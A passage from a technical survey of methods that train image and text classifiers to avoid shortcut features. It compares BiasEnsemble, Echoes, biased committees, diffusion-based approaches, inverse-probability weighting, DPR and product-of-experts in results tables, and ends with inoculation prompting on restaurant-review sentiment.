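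| Dogs & Cats | 80 | 12.00% | 9.50% | 85.89% | 88.60% |
| BAR | 14 | 60.00% | 51.42% | 97.24% | 98.39% |

The filter works almost perfectly on Colored MNIST, leaving only about seven exceptions. On BAR, half of the exceptions remain, but that is also only about seven photographs.

Voting helps mainly by keeping more of the aligned examples. On BFFHQ, it removed almost no additional exceptions. If the five networks had each kept 24.47% of the exceptions independently, at least three would have kept the same exception only about 10% of the time. The actual figure was 24.37%, which suggests that the networks mostly kept the same faces, perhaps because those faces look typical of the other gender. Adding more networks would not remove such exceptions.

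Lee and colleagues also tried keeping only the examples on which all five networks were confident. This left 2.29% of the exceptions in BFFHQ but also only 57.48% of the aligned faces, and accuracy fell from 75.08% to 70.00%. The controlled test had likewise shown that a purer training set gave worse results if it was much smaller.

| Dataset | Exceptions | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | With BiasEnsemble |
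|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 1% | 51.14% | 76.81% | 81.17% |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 82.82% | 89.65% | 90.04% |
| BFFHQ | 1% | 60.96% | 69.24% | 75.08% |
| BFFHQ | 5% | 82.88% | 79.80% | 85.48% |
| Dogs & Cats | 1% | 48.06% | 71.72% | 81.52% |
| Dogs & Cats | 5% | 69.88% | 84.32% | 88.60% |
| BAR | 1% | 70.55% | 70.16% | 73.36% |
| BAR | 5% | 82.53% | 82.95% | 83.87% |

The filter improved accuracy in every row. On BFFHQ with 5% exceptions, it raised accuracy from below that of ordinary training to above it. Like the SelecMix results, these figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best test accuracy during training. They are averaged over five runs.

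Using more networks does not by itself produce the gain. When Lee and colleagues averaged the predictions of five GCE-trained biased networks without removing any data, accuracy on Colored MNIST fell from 76.81% to 66.73%, because each network kept learning from the exceptions. The filter also depends on GCE. With cross-entropy in the first step, accuracy on Dogs & Cats was 71.84%, no better than without the filter. The five short runs add only 10% to the number of training iterations.

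### Lowering the weight of mistakes

BiasEnsemble keeps or discards each example once, early in training. In *Echoes*, Hu, Tu and Sang (2023) instead reduce an example's weight gradually. They had found that biased networks trained with cross-entropy or GCE memorized the exceptions in versions of CelebA and UrbanCars with two shortcuts each. UrbanCars consists of composite pictures of city and country cars in which the background and a nearby object usually match the type of car.

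Hu, Tu and Sang also criticized stopping after an epoch or two, when the network still misclassifies many aligned examples. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) nonetheless trains its biased network for a single epoch on CelebA and uses that network's predictions in place of shortcut labels.

In Echoes, every example starts with a weight of 1. After each epoch, the method halves the weights of the examples that the biased network misclassifies, but only in classes where the error rate is below a threshold (30% or 50%, depending on the dataset). A higher rate suggests that the network has not yet learned that class's shortcut. The robust network trains at the same time with the inverse weights, rescaled so that every class has the same total weight.

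If the biased network misclassifies an exception in each of the first ten epochs, the exception's weight falls to 1/1,024 in that network and rises to 1,024, before rescaling, in the robust network. If the biased network misclassifies an aligned example twice and then learns it, the weights are 1/4 and 4. The process reinforces itself because the biased network is less likely to learn an example with less weight, so that example is more likely to lose weight again. Mislabeled examples can also keep doubling in weight in the robust network.

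In the next table, average accuracy gives each group equal weight. The first three rows are tasks on CelebA, with gender and age as the shortcuts.

| Task | Ordinary, worst group | Just Train Twice, worst group | Echoes, worst group | Ordinary, average | Echoes, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 36.0% | 38.7% | 58.7% | 76.0% | 69.5% |
| Narrow eyes | 13.1% | 12.5% | 48.3% | 60.6% | 62.1% |
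| Arched eyebrows | 9.6% | 12.8% | 35.5% | 61.9% | 58.0% |
| UrbanCars | 19.2% | 33.3% | 48.5% | 60.6% | 63.2% |
| BFFHQ, 1% exceptions | 40.4% | 41.2% | 52.0% | 74.4% | 70.9% |

Worst-group accuracy rises by 12 to 35 points, though average accuracy falls on three of the five tasks. The comparison probably overstates Echoes' advantage somewhat. Hu, Tu and Sang report accuracy after the last epoch rather than using a validation set to choose a stopping point, which puts methods that depend on tuning at a disadvantage. Even group DRO, which had the shortcut labels, reached only 37.9% on the smiling task. However, someone with no group labels for tuning would face the same conditions.

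Echoes seems to work mainly by preventing memorization. Its biased network correctly classified 65.5% of new bias-conflicting images from CelebA and 45.3% from UrbanCars, compared with 68.4% and 49.9% for a GCE-trained network. It therefore used the core feature only slightly less than the GCE-trained network did. The two networks differed mainly on the training data, where the Echoes network's error rate on bias-conflicting examples stayed high throughout training.

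Hu, Tu and Sang justify giving up part of the data with another experiment. When they trained on only 20% of the UrbanCars training images, accuracy on aligned test images fell from 92.4% to 85.2%, a small drop given how much data they removed. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that even this drop matters, because the robust network then gives extra weight to many aligned examples that the biased network failed to learn.

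### A committee trained on small samples

In *Learning Debiased Classifier with Biased Committee*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2022) keep the exceptions to the shortcut but show each biased classifier very few of them. They train a committee of 30 or 40 small classifiers, each on its own random sample of the data. For CelebA, each sample has 300 images, including two or three of blond men on average. Most members therefore learn the shortcut, but each from different images.

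The weight of an example in the robust network depends on the share of members that classify it correctly:

weight = 1 / (share correct + 0.02)

An example that every member classifies correctly has a weight of 0.98. The weight is 1.9 if half of them classify it correctly, 8.3 if a tenth do, and 50 if none do. The rule therefore emphasizes examples that nearly all members get wrong, and a mistake by one unusual classifier has little effect.

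Kim and colleagues also train each committee member to imitate the robust network's predictions on examples outside that member's own sample, so the committee gradually becomes less biased. Exceptions that the robust network already predicts well then lose weight, which leaves the hardest ones with relatively more. Lee and colleagues instead try to keep the biased network as biased as possible throughout.

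On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 38.5% with ordinary training, 64.1% with a single biased classifier, 81.3% with the committee and 85.5% when the robust network was also used to train the committee. The single-classifier version also differed from the committee in its weighting rule, which gave every misclassified example a weight of 50 and every other example a weight of 1.

The committee contributed much less elsewhere. All the classifiers in this method use features from a frozen network pretrained on the same images without class labels, which makes the features less dependent on the shortcut. On BAR, ordinary training reached 35.32% without these features and 60.88% with them, while the whole method reached 62.03%. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from the features. The pattern was similar on NICO, a set of animal photographs with varying surroundings.

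Kim and colleagues give a good reason not to rely on one biased classifier. On CelebA, the share of true exceptions among its errors changed considerably with the learning rate, and by up to 4 points with the random starting weights alone. The results of their own method still varied noticeably between runs on this dataset. *Medical Image Debiasing by Learning Adaptive Agreement from a Biased Council* (2024) develops the idea for medical images, using a "council" of several classification heads trained with GCE. A second network uses the exceptions to learn a different rule while keeping the useful information in the aligned images.

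Choosing training examples carefully can also replace reweighting when training the robust network. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi show that common measures of an example's difficulty mostly reflect its shortcut feature. They score the difficulty of the core feature and the shortcut separately, then choose informative examples with and without the shortcut. Ordinary training on the chosen examples, as little as 10% of the original data, outperformed existing methods for training robust networks.

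### Training the biased network on generated images

Any filter lets some exceptions through. *Diffusing DeBias* (Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by training the biased network only on generated images, with none of the original training images. The images come from a conditional diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures and can then turn pure noise into a new picture step by step, given a class label. If 95% of the waterbirds in the diffusion model's training data are on water, then most of the waterbirds it generates should be on water too. The biased network trains on these pictures with ordinary cross-entropy.

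A setting called guidance can make the generated images more typical of their class than the training data. At each step, the generator predicts the noise in the current picture x twice, once with the class label y and once without it. It then combines the two predictions:

ε = (1 + w) ε(x, y) − w ε(x)

With w = 0, it uses only the prediction for the class. A larger w pushes the picture further in the direction that distinguishes the class from images in general. In terms of probabilities, the combined prediction points toward pictures that are likely under

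p(x | y) × p(y | x)^w

The second factor favors pictures whose class is easy to tell. Suppose the generator estimated p(y | x) from the background alone. In the Waterbirds training data, 85.2% of the birds on water are waterbirds, compared with 1.6% of the birds on land. With w = 1, guidance would then raise the share of generated waterbirds that appear on water from 95% to 99.9%. If the generator estimated p(y | x) from the bird alone, the second factor would be the same for both backgrounds and the share would stay at 95%. This calculation is approximate because the generator applies guidance separately at each noise level, but it shows why guidance can amplify a shortcut.

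Ciranni and colleagues generated 1,000 images per class. Two annotators checked the images for the expected shortcut, and automatic captions of the Waterbirds images often mentioned land or water. The biased network was a DenseNet-121 image network pretrained on ImageNet. After training it, Ciranni and colleagues kept it fixed and used its output on the real images in one of two ways.

The first way infers groups for group DRO, counting an example as an exception if the biased network misclassifies it and its loss is more than three standard deviations above the average. The second way uses Learning from Failure but replaces its GCE-trained network with the biased network. The weighting formula is the same, but the biased network is no longer trained alongside the robust one, so its losses on the exceptions cannot fall during training.

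The table gives worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds, bias-conflicting accuracy for BFFHQ with 0.5% exceptions, and average test accuracy for BAR.

| Method | Waterbirds | BFFHQ | BAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.60% | 60.13% | 51.85% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.00% | 62.97% | 62.98% |
| Just Train Twice | 83.80% | 62.20% | 68.53% |
| Generated images, then group DRO | 90.81% | 74.67% | 70.40% |
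| Generated images, then Learning from Failure | 91.56% | 70.93% | 72.81% |

On Waterbirds, the second version matched group DRO with true group labels, which reached 91.40%. It scored 8 to 14 points higher than the original Learning from Failure, even though both used the same weighting rule. Part of that gain may come from the pretrained DenseNet, since the networks differ in more than their training data.

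Ciranni and colleagues report that the biased network's mistakes identified aligned and conflicting examples with 89% accuracy on Waterbirds and 96% on BFFHQ. If these are shares of the whole training set, calling every example aligned would score higher, at 95% and 99.5%. On BFFHQ, 96% accuracy would mean sorting about 768 of the 19,200 faces wrongly, when only 96 are conflicting. Even if the network misclassified all 96, they would make up just 11% of its mistakes. This explains why the extra loss threshold was useful there. Without it, group DRO reached 71.40% on BFFHQ instead of 74.67%, while the results on Waterbirds and BAR changed by less than half a point.

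The method needs few generated images. On Waterbirds, the version based on Learning from Failure reached 90.03% with 200 images in total and 91.56% with 2,000. The version with group DRO needed more images to reach a similar level, rising from 87.10% to 90.81% over the same range.

Guidance had a less regular effect. For the version based on Learning from Failure, worst-group accuracy was 87.07% at w = 0, 91.56% at w = 1, 88.01% at w = 2 and 89.87% at w = 3. These differences are as large as the gaps between many competing methods, although Ciranni and colleagues describe them as limited. The main Waterbirds results use the best setting from these tests, so they are probably a little optimistic. Even without guidance, the method did far better than the original Learning from Failure. This suggests that keeping the real exceptions out of the biased network's training data matters more than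 making the generated images extremely biased.

Ciranni and colleagues tested whether the method does harm when there is no shortcut to remove by applying it to the ordinary CIFAR-10 dataset. Test accuracy was 84.16% with group DRO and 83.87% with Learning from Failure, compared with 83.26% for ordinary training. The result is reassuring, but CIFAR-10 has few wrong labels, and a dataset with many would be a harder test.

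The main drawback is the time needed to train the diffusion model. Training on BFFHQ took about 14 hours on one Nvidia A30 graphics processor, even though Ciranni and colleagues reduced the images to 64 × 64 pixels. BiasEnsemble, by comparison, needs only 10% more training. Diffusion models also produce worse images when trained on little data, which limits the method on very small datasets.

The generator may also reproduce the shortcut less strongly than expected. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with Diffusing DeBias, tested this by generating images from the same trained models with different settings and measuring the share that matched the shortcut. Stronger guidance raised this share above its level in the training data, but weak guidance combined with few steps could lower it below that level. When Stable Diffusion, a large public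 image generator, was asked for portraits of lawyers, the share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% when only the number of steps changed.

Roos and colleagues suggest that using few steps causes numerical errors early in generation, which push some images away from the most common pattern. Anyone training a biased network on generated images should therefore use enough steps and count the exceptions in a sample first. In the Stable Diffusion test, image quality stopped improving while the share of men was still rising, so checking quality alone is not enough.

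### Generating the exceptions instead

Generated images can also be used to train the robust network. *Debiasing Classifiers by Amplifying Bias with Latent Diffusion and Large Language Models* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such method, DiffuBias. Despite the paper's title, DiffuBias generates more exceptions to the shortcut, whereas Diffusing DeBias generates more aligned examples. The method trains a biased network with GCE and selects the 100 training images with the highest loss. A vision-language model writes three captions for each image, and a filter discards captions that contain none of the most frequent relevant words, such as the class names. A pretrained image generator turns the remaining captions into new images, which are added to the training data.

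Ko and colleagues compared their method with several others. The table shows the results with 1% exceptions, including their figures for BiasEnsemble.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | With BiasEnsemble | DiffuBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 25.82% | 33.57% | 34.77% | 30.82% |
| BFFHQ | 60.96% | 69.89% | 75.08% | 79.48% |
| Dogs & Cats | 48.06% | 71.72% | 81.52% | 84.17% |
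| BAR | 70.55% | 69.92% | 73.36% | 74.35% |

The method works well on photographs but poorly on Corrupted CIFAR-10, where the shortcut is a type of image damage. The captions described the object but often left out the fog or blur, so the generated images did not reliably contain the unusual combination of object and damage. Ko and colleagues expect similar difficulties with medical images, which general-purpose generators handle badly.

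The selection of 100 images is also crude. Lee and colleagues' version of BAR with 1% exceptions contains only 14 exceptions, so at least 86 of the 100 selected images would be aligned. Some of the improvement on BAR must then come from the variety of the generated pictures. The generator was trained on a very large outside collection of images, an advantage that Learning from Failure and BiasEnsemble do not have. The paper also gives inconsistent results for the complete method on Dogs & Cats, reporting 73.51% in its test of the caption filter and 84.17% elsewhere.

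DiffuBias needs no generator training, and producing the images for BFFHQ took 3 hours on one Nvidia A100, a faster processor than the A30. However, its faulty images go straight into the robust network's training data, whereas only the biased network learns from the faulty images that Diffusing DeBias generates. Some of the faces DiffuBias generated for BFFHQ did not match their age label.

*BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) does not use a biased network. A vision-language model lists keywords for every training image. For each class, the method considers only the keywords that make the class more likely and looks for the one with the highest mutual information, the amount by which knowing the keyword reduces uncertainty about the class. The background in Waterbirds has 0.54 bits of mutual information with the label. A keyword that appeared in only one photograph, of a waterbird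 in snow, would have about 0.0004 bits and would rank far lower.

An image-editing model then changes either the shortcut or the class. For BFFHQ, one instruction turns a young woman into a young man, and another turns her into an old woman. Both edited images are exceptions and are added to the original training set. Seo and colleagues report that this works even when all the original training images are aligned. In that case, filtering, reweighting and committees have no exceptions to emphasize.

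The method's weak point is its choice of keyword, because mutual information does not distinguish shortcuts from core features. The method excludes the keyword for the class itself, such as "old", but "gray hair" might still rank above "man" in a collection of older faces. The editing model would then remove a legitimate sign of age and leave the label unchanged. A person therefore still has to decide which detected keywords the classifier should ignore.

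## Other ways to use a biased network's predictions

Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure both use a biased network's predictions to give exceptions more weight when training the robust network, but neither calculates how much weight an exception needs. Just Train Twice repeats the error set a tuned number of times, and Learning from Failure uses a ratio of losses that Nam and colleagues chose because it behaves sensibly. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) derive the weight from probability in *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective*.

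### Weights from probability

They split every input into a core feature u and a shortcut feature b. Ordinary training averages the loss over combinations that occur with probability p(b) × p(u | b). The correlation is in the second factor, because the shortcut makes some values of the core feature much more likely than others. Dividing each example's loss by that factor cancels it:

p(b) × p(u | b) × loss / p(u | b) = p(b) × loss

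Since the core feature determines the label y, the weight is in practice 1 / p(y | b).

Suppose 100 training photographs share a background, and 95 of them are aligned and 5 conflicting. Each aligned photograph gets a weight of 1/0.95, or 1.05, and each conflicting one gets 1/0.05, or 20. Both kinds then have a total weight of 100, so the background no longer helps to predict the label. The same calculation for Waterbirds gives these weights:

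| Group | Training examples | p(label given background) | Weight | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0.852 | 1.17 | 1,241 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 0.148 | 6.74 | 1,241 |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.984 | 1.02 | 3,554 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 0.016 | 63.5 | 3,554 |

An exception on land needs more than nine times the weight of an exception on water, so a single upsampling factor, like the one Liu and colleagues tried on the true exceptions, cannot suit both groups.

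Statisticians use the same weights, under the name inverse probability weighting, to estimate a treatment's effect from data without random assignment. In Do and colleagues' version, the core feature is the treatment, the label is the outcome and the shortcut is a confounder, a third factor connected to both. They prove that the weighted loss is an upper bound on the loss of a classifier that predicts the label from the causal effect of the core feature alone. The two losses are equal when the prediction does not depend on the shortcut. The proof requires every combination of label and shortcut to have some chance of occurring. If the training data contain no waterbirds on land, for example, weighting cannot make up for their absence.

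### Estimating the probability with a biased network

Without shortcut labels, nobody can count how often each label goes with each shortcut value. Do and colleagues use a biased network instead. If it looks only at the shortcut, the probability it gives to an example's label is an estimate of p(y | b). They train it with GCE and set

weight = min(1 / p, γ)

where p is the biased network's probability for the correct label and γ is a cap that keeps the weight finite when p is close to zero. They then rescale the weights so that the largest is 10.

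The estimate fails if the biased network memorizes the exceptions. In the example above, if the network fits the five exceptions until it gives each a probability of 0.9, the weight of each falls from 20 to 1.1, and their total weight from 100 to 5.6. The estimate also fails if the network learns the core feature. On Colored MNIST with 5% exceptions, the biased network reached about 90% test accuracy after ten epochs, so Do and colleagues had to stop training after one or two. With 1% exceptions or fewer, ten epochs worked best. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 0.5% exceptions, any training length between 100 and 160 epochs worked, because the network hardly learned the objects.

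GCE causes a separate problem. A network that it has made thoroughly biased identifies the exceptions well, but its probabilities are a poor measure of how common they are. Consider a network that can use only the shortcut, in a two-class task where the usual label is right 95% of the time. Cross-entropy is lowest when the network gives the two labels probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. GCE is lowest when the probabilities are proportional to 0.95 and 0.05 each raised to the power 1/(1 − q). At q = 0.7, the rarer label gets a probability of about 0.00005, and an exception would get a weight of about 18,000 instead of 20. The cap therefore has to set the weight of the exceptions, which makes the method similar to upsampling the error set by a factor of γ.

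Do and colleagues argue that the right cap is the ratio of aligned to conflicting examples. On Colored MNIST with 0.5% conflicting images, this ratio is 0.995/0.005, or about 200, and accuracy on conflicting images was highest at that cap. But their formula gives a weight of 1,800 if the conflicting images in a given color are spread evenly over the other nine digits, because each digit then has a probability of 0.005/9. With a cap of 200, a color's usual digit is still about nine times as likely as any other digit after weighting. The theory therefore matches the experiment less closely than they suggest. A larger cap may do worse because it leaves the aligned images with almost no influence, and accuracy on those images fell steadily as the cap rose. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with the same share of conflicting images, the best caps were between 2,000 and 5,000.

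The table compares the method with Learning from Failure and PGD. PGD (Ahn, Kim and Yun, 2023) samples each example in proportion to the size of the biased network's gradient on it. The CelebA data are subsets with a controlled share of exceptions.

| Dataset | Exceptions | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | PGD | Inverse probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 80.18% | 93.38% | 96.15% | 95.57% |
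| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 28.00% | 41.95% | 44.89% | 45.76% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 1% | 34.56% | 53.36% | 47.38% | 51.64% |
| CelebA subset | 0.5% | 77.43% | 77.81% | 78.07% | 87.54% |
| CelebA subset | 5% | 86.35% | 80.22% | 83.47% | 87.43% |
| BAR | – | 68.45% | 62.09% | 70.49% | 71.24% |

Inverse-probability weighting beats ordinary training in every row, though it is not always the best of the three methods. The other two sometimes do worse than ordinary training. Do and colleagues say its main weakness is that both the cap and the length of training depend on the share of exceptions, which a user normally does not know.

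The figures for Colored MNIST are much higher than Nam and colleagues' results, partly because Do and colleagues used a convolutional network and more distinct colors. They found that published results for Learning from Failure on this dataset, with 0.5% exceptions, range from 52.50% to 91.35%, and traced at least some of this variation to the biased network. When that network lacked batch normalization layers, which keep the scale of a network's internal values steady, its loss sometimes jumped into the hundreds on all images and never recovered. Aligned images then got weights close to 1 instead of 0.

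Multiplying an example's loss by its weight is statistically the same as showing the network that example more often, but the results differ in practice. When Do and colleagues used the true shortcut labels on a version of Corrupted CIFAR-10 in which 0.5% of examples were exceptions to the shortcut, weighting the loss gave 36.50% accuracy and weighted sampling gave 31.02%. Sampling did well early in training and then deteriorated, probably because the network kept seeing the same few exceptions.

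### Sampling by disagreement

Han, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Disagreement Probability*, nevertheless chose sampling, and started from a goal for the robust network. It should do equally well on aligned and conflicting examples, so they minimize whichever of the two average losses is larger:

minimize over θ: max(average loss on aligned examples, average loss on conflicting examples)

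Group DRO has a similar objective but needs a separate group for every combination of label and shortcut. Here there are only two groups. As long as the conflicting examples have the higher loss, the maximum is simply their average loss, which can also be written as a weighted sum over all the data. Each example's weight is then proportional to the probability that it is conflicting. Han and colleagues replace this unknown quantity with the probability that the biased network disagrees with the label, 1 − p. Their method, Disagreement Probability based Resampling (DPR), draws each training example with probability

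r = (1 − p) / (sum of 1 − p over all examples)

In a two-class task where the biased network's probabilities are correct, this rule and inverse-probability weighting balance the data in the same way. A conflicting example has a disagreement probability of 0.95 and an aligned example 0.05, while their inverse-probability weights are 20 and 1.05, so the ratio is 19 under both rules. The rules respond differently when the biased network is faulty. The next table shows the conflicting examples' share of the total weight in a dataset of 95 aligned and 5 conflicting examples.

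| Biased network | p, aligned | p, conflicting | 1/p | 1/p, capped at 20 | 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct probabilities | 0.95 | 0.05 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Overconfident | 0.999 | 0.001 | 98% | 51% | 98% |
| Exceptions memorized | 0.95 | 0.90 | 5% | 5% | 10% |

No rule can correct for memorization. Overconfidence is a particular danger for DPR, because a robust network trained almost entirely on exceptions can learn the shortcut in reverse. Han and colleagues divide the biased network's logits by a temperature before calculating the probabilities, which they stress must be well calibrated. In the second row, a temperature of about 2.3 would restore the correct probabilities, but here too, choosing the temperature requires knowing roughly how common the exceptions are.

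DPR was tested on six datasets. One of them, Multi-bias MNIST, puts a digit in the same picture as a letter, an item of clothing and a Japanese character, each in its own color. The seven features other than the digit's shape all serve as shortcuts. Logit correction, listed in the table, is a 2023 method that uses a biased network to adjust the robust network's outputs.

| Dataset and measure | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | PGD | Logit correction | DPR |
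|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 0.5% exceptions, unbiased | 60.94% | 85.84% | 96.88% | 97.25% | 97.52% |
| Multi-bias MNIST, 10% exceptions, unbiased | 25.23% | 25.34% | 61.38% | 25.86% | 62.21% |
| Multi-bias MNIST, 30% exceptions, unbiased | 87.61% | 85.44% | 90.76% | 89.57% | 94.04% |
| BFFHQ, bias-conflicting | 55.93% | 56.13% | 70.07% | 70.60% | 76.80% |
| BAR, bias-conflicting | 63.15% | 63.62% | 65.39% | 63.45% | 66.11% |
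| CelebA, worst group | 47.7% | 81.5% | 88.8% | 88.1% | 88.9% |
| CivilComments, worst group | 58.6% | 69.3% | 70.6% | 70.3% | 70.9% |

DPR has the highest figure in every row, but only its leads on BFFHQ and on Multi-bias MNIST with 30% exceptions are clearly larger than the variation between runs. On BAR, for example, it leads by 0.7 points, with a standard deviation of 3.3. On CivilComments, DPR sharply reduced average accuracy, from 92.1% with ordinary training to 82.9%, while PGD nearly matched its worst-group result with no loss in average accuracy.

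DPR copies the biased network's parameters into the robust network before training it, so that the conflicting examples begin with the higher loss, as the derivation requires. Much of the benefit depends on this step. On Colored MNIST with 0.5% exceptions, the complete method reached 97.52%, but only 66.47% when the robust network did not start from the biased one. When it did, but without GCE or random changes to the images, DPR reached 89.06%. BAM had shown a similar advantage from continuing to train the biased network. One possible reason is that a new network has to learn almost everything from a few hundred repeated exceptions, while the biased network has already learned useful features from the full dataset.

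The random changes include color shifts, which Do and colleagues avoided because these can remove a color shortcut by themselves. The color shifts do not seem to explain the result on Colored MNIST, where adding both GCE and the random changes without the biased start improved accuracy by only 0.3 points. On BFFHQ, however, the biased start alone gave 57.47% accuracy on conflicting faces, and GCE and the random changes added more than 19 points.

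Han and colleagues also prove a bound on the difference between the two groups' expected losses. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is no larger than

2 × (the larger average training loss) + C × √(8 ln(2/δ) / n)

where C is the largest possible loss on one example and n is the size of the smaller group. For the 96 exceptions in BFFHQ and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.55C, so the theorem allows a gap of more than half the largest possible loss even when the training loss is zero. Han and colleagues suggest that upsampling reduces this term too, but showing the network the same 96 faces repeatedly does not give it new ones.

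### Combining the two networks' predictions

Weights change how strongly an example affects training. Another approach leaves every weight at 1 and changes the prediction that the loss evaluates. Clark and colleagues and He and colleagues both did this for language tasks in 2019, using a helper model limited to a known shortcut. During training, they multiplied the helper's probabilities p_B by those of the main model, p_M, and rescaled the products to add up to 1:

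p(c | x) = p_M(c | x) p_B(c | x) / Σₖ p_M(k | x) p_B(k | x)

The sum runs over all classes k. Multiplying the probabilities in this way, called a product of experts, is the same as adding the logarithm of the helper's probability for each class to the main model's logit for that class. The loss is the ordinary cross-entropy of the combined prediction, and it updates only the main model. At test time, the main model predicts alone.

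The pull on the correct class's logit in the main model is 1 minus the combined probability of that class. For two classes, it works out as follows:

| Helper: p for correct label | Main model: p for correct label | Combined p | Pull on the main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No helper | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the helper already gives the right answer, an undecided main model receives only a small gradient. When the helper is wrong, the gradient is nearly twice what an undecided model would receive without a helper. In the last row, the main model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 but still receives as large a gradient as an undecided model without a helper, because it has to outweigh the helper's wrong prediction. BAM's per-example variables are also added to the logits, but they fit the exceptions so that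 the network learns the shortcut, whereas the helper fits the shortcut so that the main model learns the rest.

The method removes the incentive to use the shortcut in the earlier example of 95 aligned and 5 conflicting photographs on one background. Without a helper, a network that gives each label a probability of 0.5 gets a pull of 95 × 0.5 toward the usual label and 5 × 0.5 away from it, so it learns to rely on the background. With a helper that gives the usual label a probability of 0.95, the pulls become 95 × 0.05 and 5 × 0.95, which both equal 4.75 and cancel out.

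An overconfident helper upsets this balance. If it gave the usual label a probability of 0.999, the exceptions would influence training about 50 times as strongly in total as the aligned photographs. A main network that could see only the background would learn to give the usual label a probability of about 2%, which would bring the combined prediction to 95%. On its own at test time, it would treat the background as evidence against the usual label. Clark and colleagues therefore developed a variant in which the main network learns how much weight to give the helper's prediction on each example.

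The formula also assumes that the shortcut and the core feature provide separate evidence about the label. In language, they often overlap, as with the word "not" in contradictions. If the helper supplies all the evidence from that word during training, the main model may lack some of that evidence when used alone.

Later versions replaced the hand-built helper with a weak one, such as the briefly trained copy that Utama and colleagues used. In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) used a much smaller language model because they expected its limited capacity to restrict it to shortcuts. However, a weak helper also gets many examples right without relying on shortcuts, and the main model then learns less from those examples too.

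In 2021, Hong and Yang used the same kind of formula for images. They replaced the helper's predictions with p(y | b), calculated from counts of known shortcut labels. Do and colleagues compared this method with inverse-probability weighting, then repeated the comparison using probabilities from a GCE-trained biased network. All the results are for data with 0.5% exceptions.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Weights, shortcut known | Combined, shortcut known | Weights, biased network | Combined, biased network |
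|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 80.18% | 96.16% | 97.44% | 95.57% | 96.91% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 28.00% | 36.50% | 45.52% | 45.76% | 38.35% |
| CelebA subset | 77.43% | 86.49% | 87.74% | 87.18% | 87.69% |

With known shortcuts, combining the predictions worked better on all three datasets. Do and colleagues say this is because combining keeps a few examples from dominating training and corrects the probability of every class, rather than only changing the influence of the whole example. With a biased network, the advantage almost disappeared on CelebA and reversed on Corrupted CIFAR-10. Correcting every class may also explain the reversal, because if the method uses the biased network's probability for every class, an error in any of them distorts the result.

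Exact probabilities also do not guarantee the best result. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, weights from the biased network beat weights from the true shortcut labels by 9 points. The biased network gives larger weights to exceptions it misclassifies more confidently, while the true labels give every exception of the same kind the same weight. The cap can also be tuned, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered.

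### Planting a shortcut that can be removed

A helper reduces what the main network can gain from the shortcut. A single network can get the same effect if it receives the shortcut as a separate input that can be switched off later. *Benign Shortcut for Debiasing* (Zhang, Sang and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach to reduce gender bias in classifiers of face photographs. The method needs a gender label for every training photograph, but not for test photographs.

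An encoder first turns the photograph into a list of features. During training, the method appends a second list, all zeros for one gender and all ones for the other, and the network learns the task from both lists with ordinary cross-entropy. If gender helps predict the label, the network can use it much more simply through these artificial features than through the face. At test time, the artificial features are all set to 0.5 for every photograph, so they no longer distinguish men from women. This approximates averaging the network's prediction over both genders.

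On CelebA, the basic version worked well for one task and hardly at all for another. Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the network used the planted features by switching them from one gender to the other and recording the average change in the probability of the correct label.

| Task | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, planted features | Gender bias, ordinary | Gender bias, planted features | Effect of switching |
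|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | 78.77% | 91.53% | 40.82% | 10.09% | 0.26 |
| Attractiveness | 76.72% | 77.25% | 26.24% | 24.06% | 0.01 |

In the attractiveness task, the network made little use of the planted features and still relied on gender information in the face. A network therefore does not always use a simple feature when one is available. Even when it uses the planted features, it may also use the original ones. Suppose a linear network, trained from zero, receives the same information twice, once in the image features and once in planted features three times as large. Gradient descent gives the planted copy nine tenths of the effect on the output and the original one tenth, which remains when the copy is switched off.

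The full version of the method therefore strengthens the planted shortcut by adding a training objective that maximizes the planted features' contribution to the prediction, so that the network relies less on the original features. Zhang and colleagues report that this version was fairer and more accurate than earlier methods on several datasets.

### Describing the shortcut in the prompt

For a language model, the removable shortcut can be a sentence in the prompt. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the behavior they do not want the model to learn, and leave the instruction out when they use the model. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting* on a shortcut in restaurant reviews, using Llama 3 8B Instruct.

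The model had to rate the sentiment of each review from 0 to 4. Every prompt also listed the topics that the review mentioned, such as food or service, which made the shortcut easier to find. Wichers and colleagues filtered the training data so that reviews mentioning ambiance always had a score of 3 or 4 and all other reviews had a score of 0, 1 or 2. They reversed this relationship in the test data, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly there. They measured the model's accuracy, averaged over the five possible scores, in at least ten training runs.

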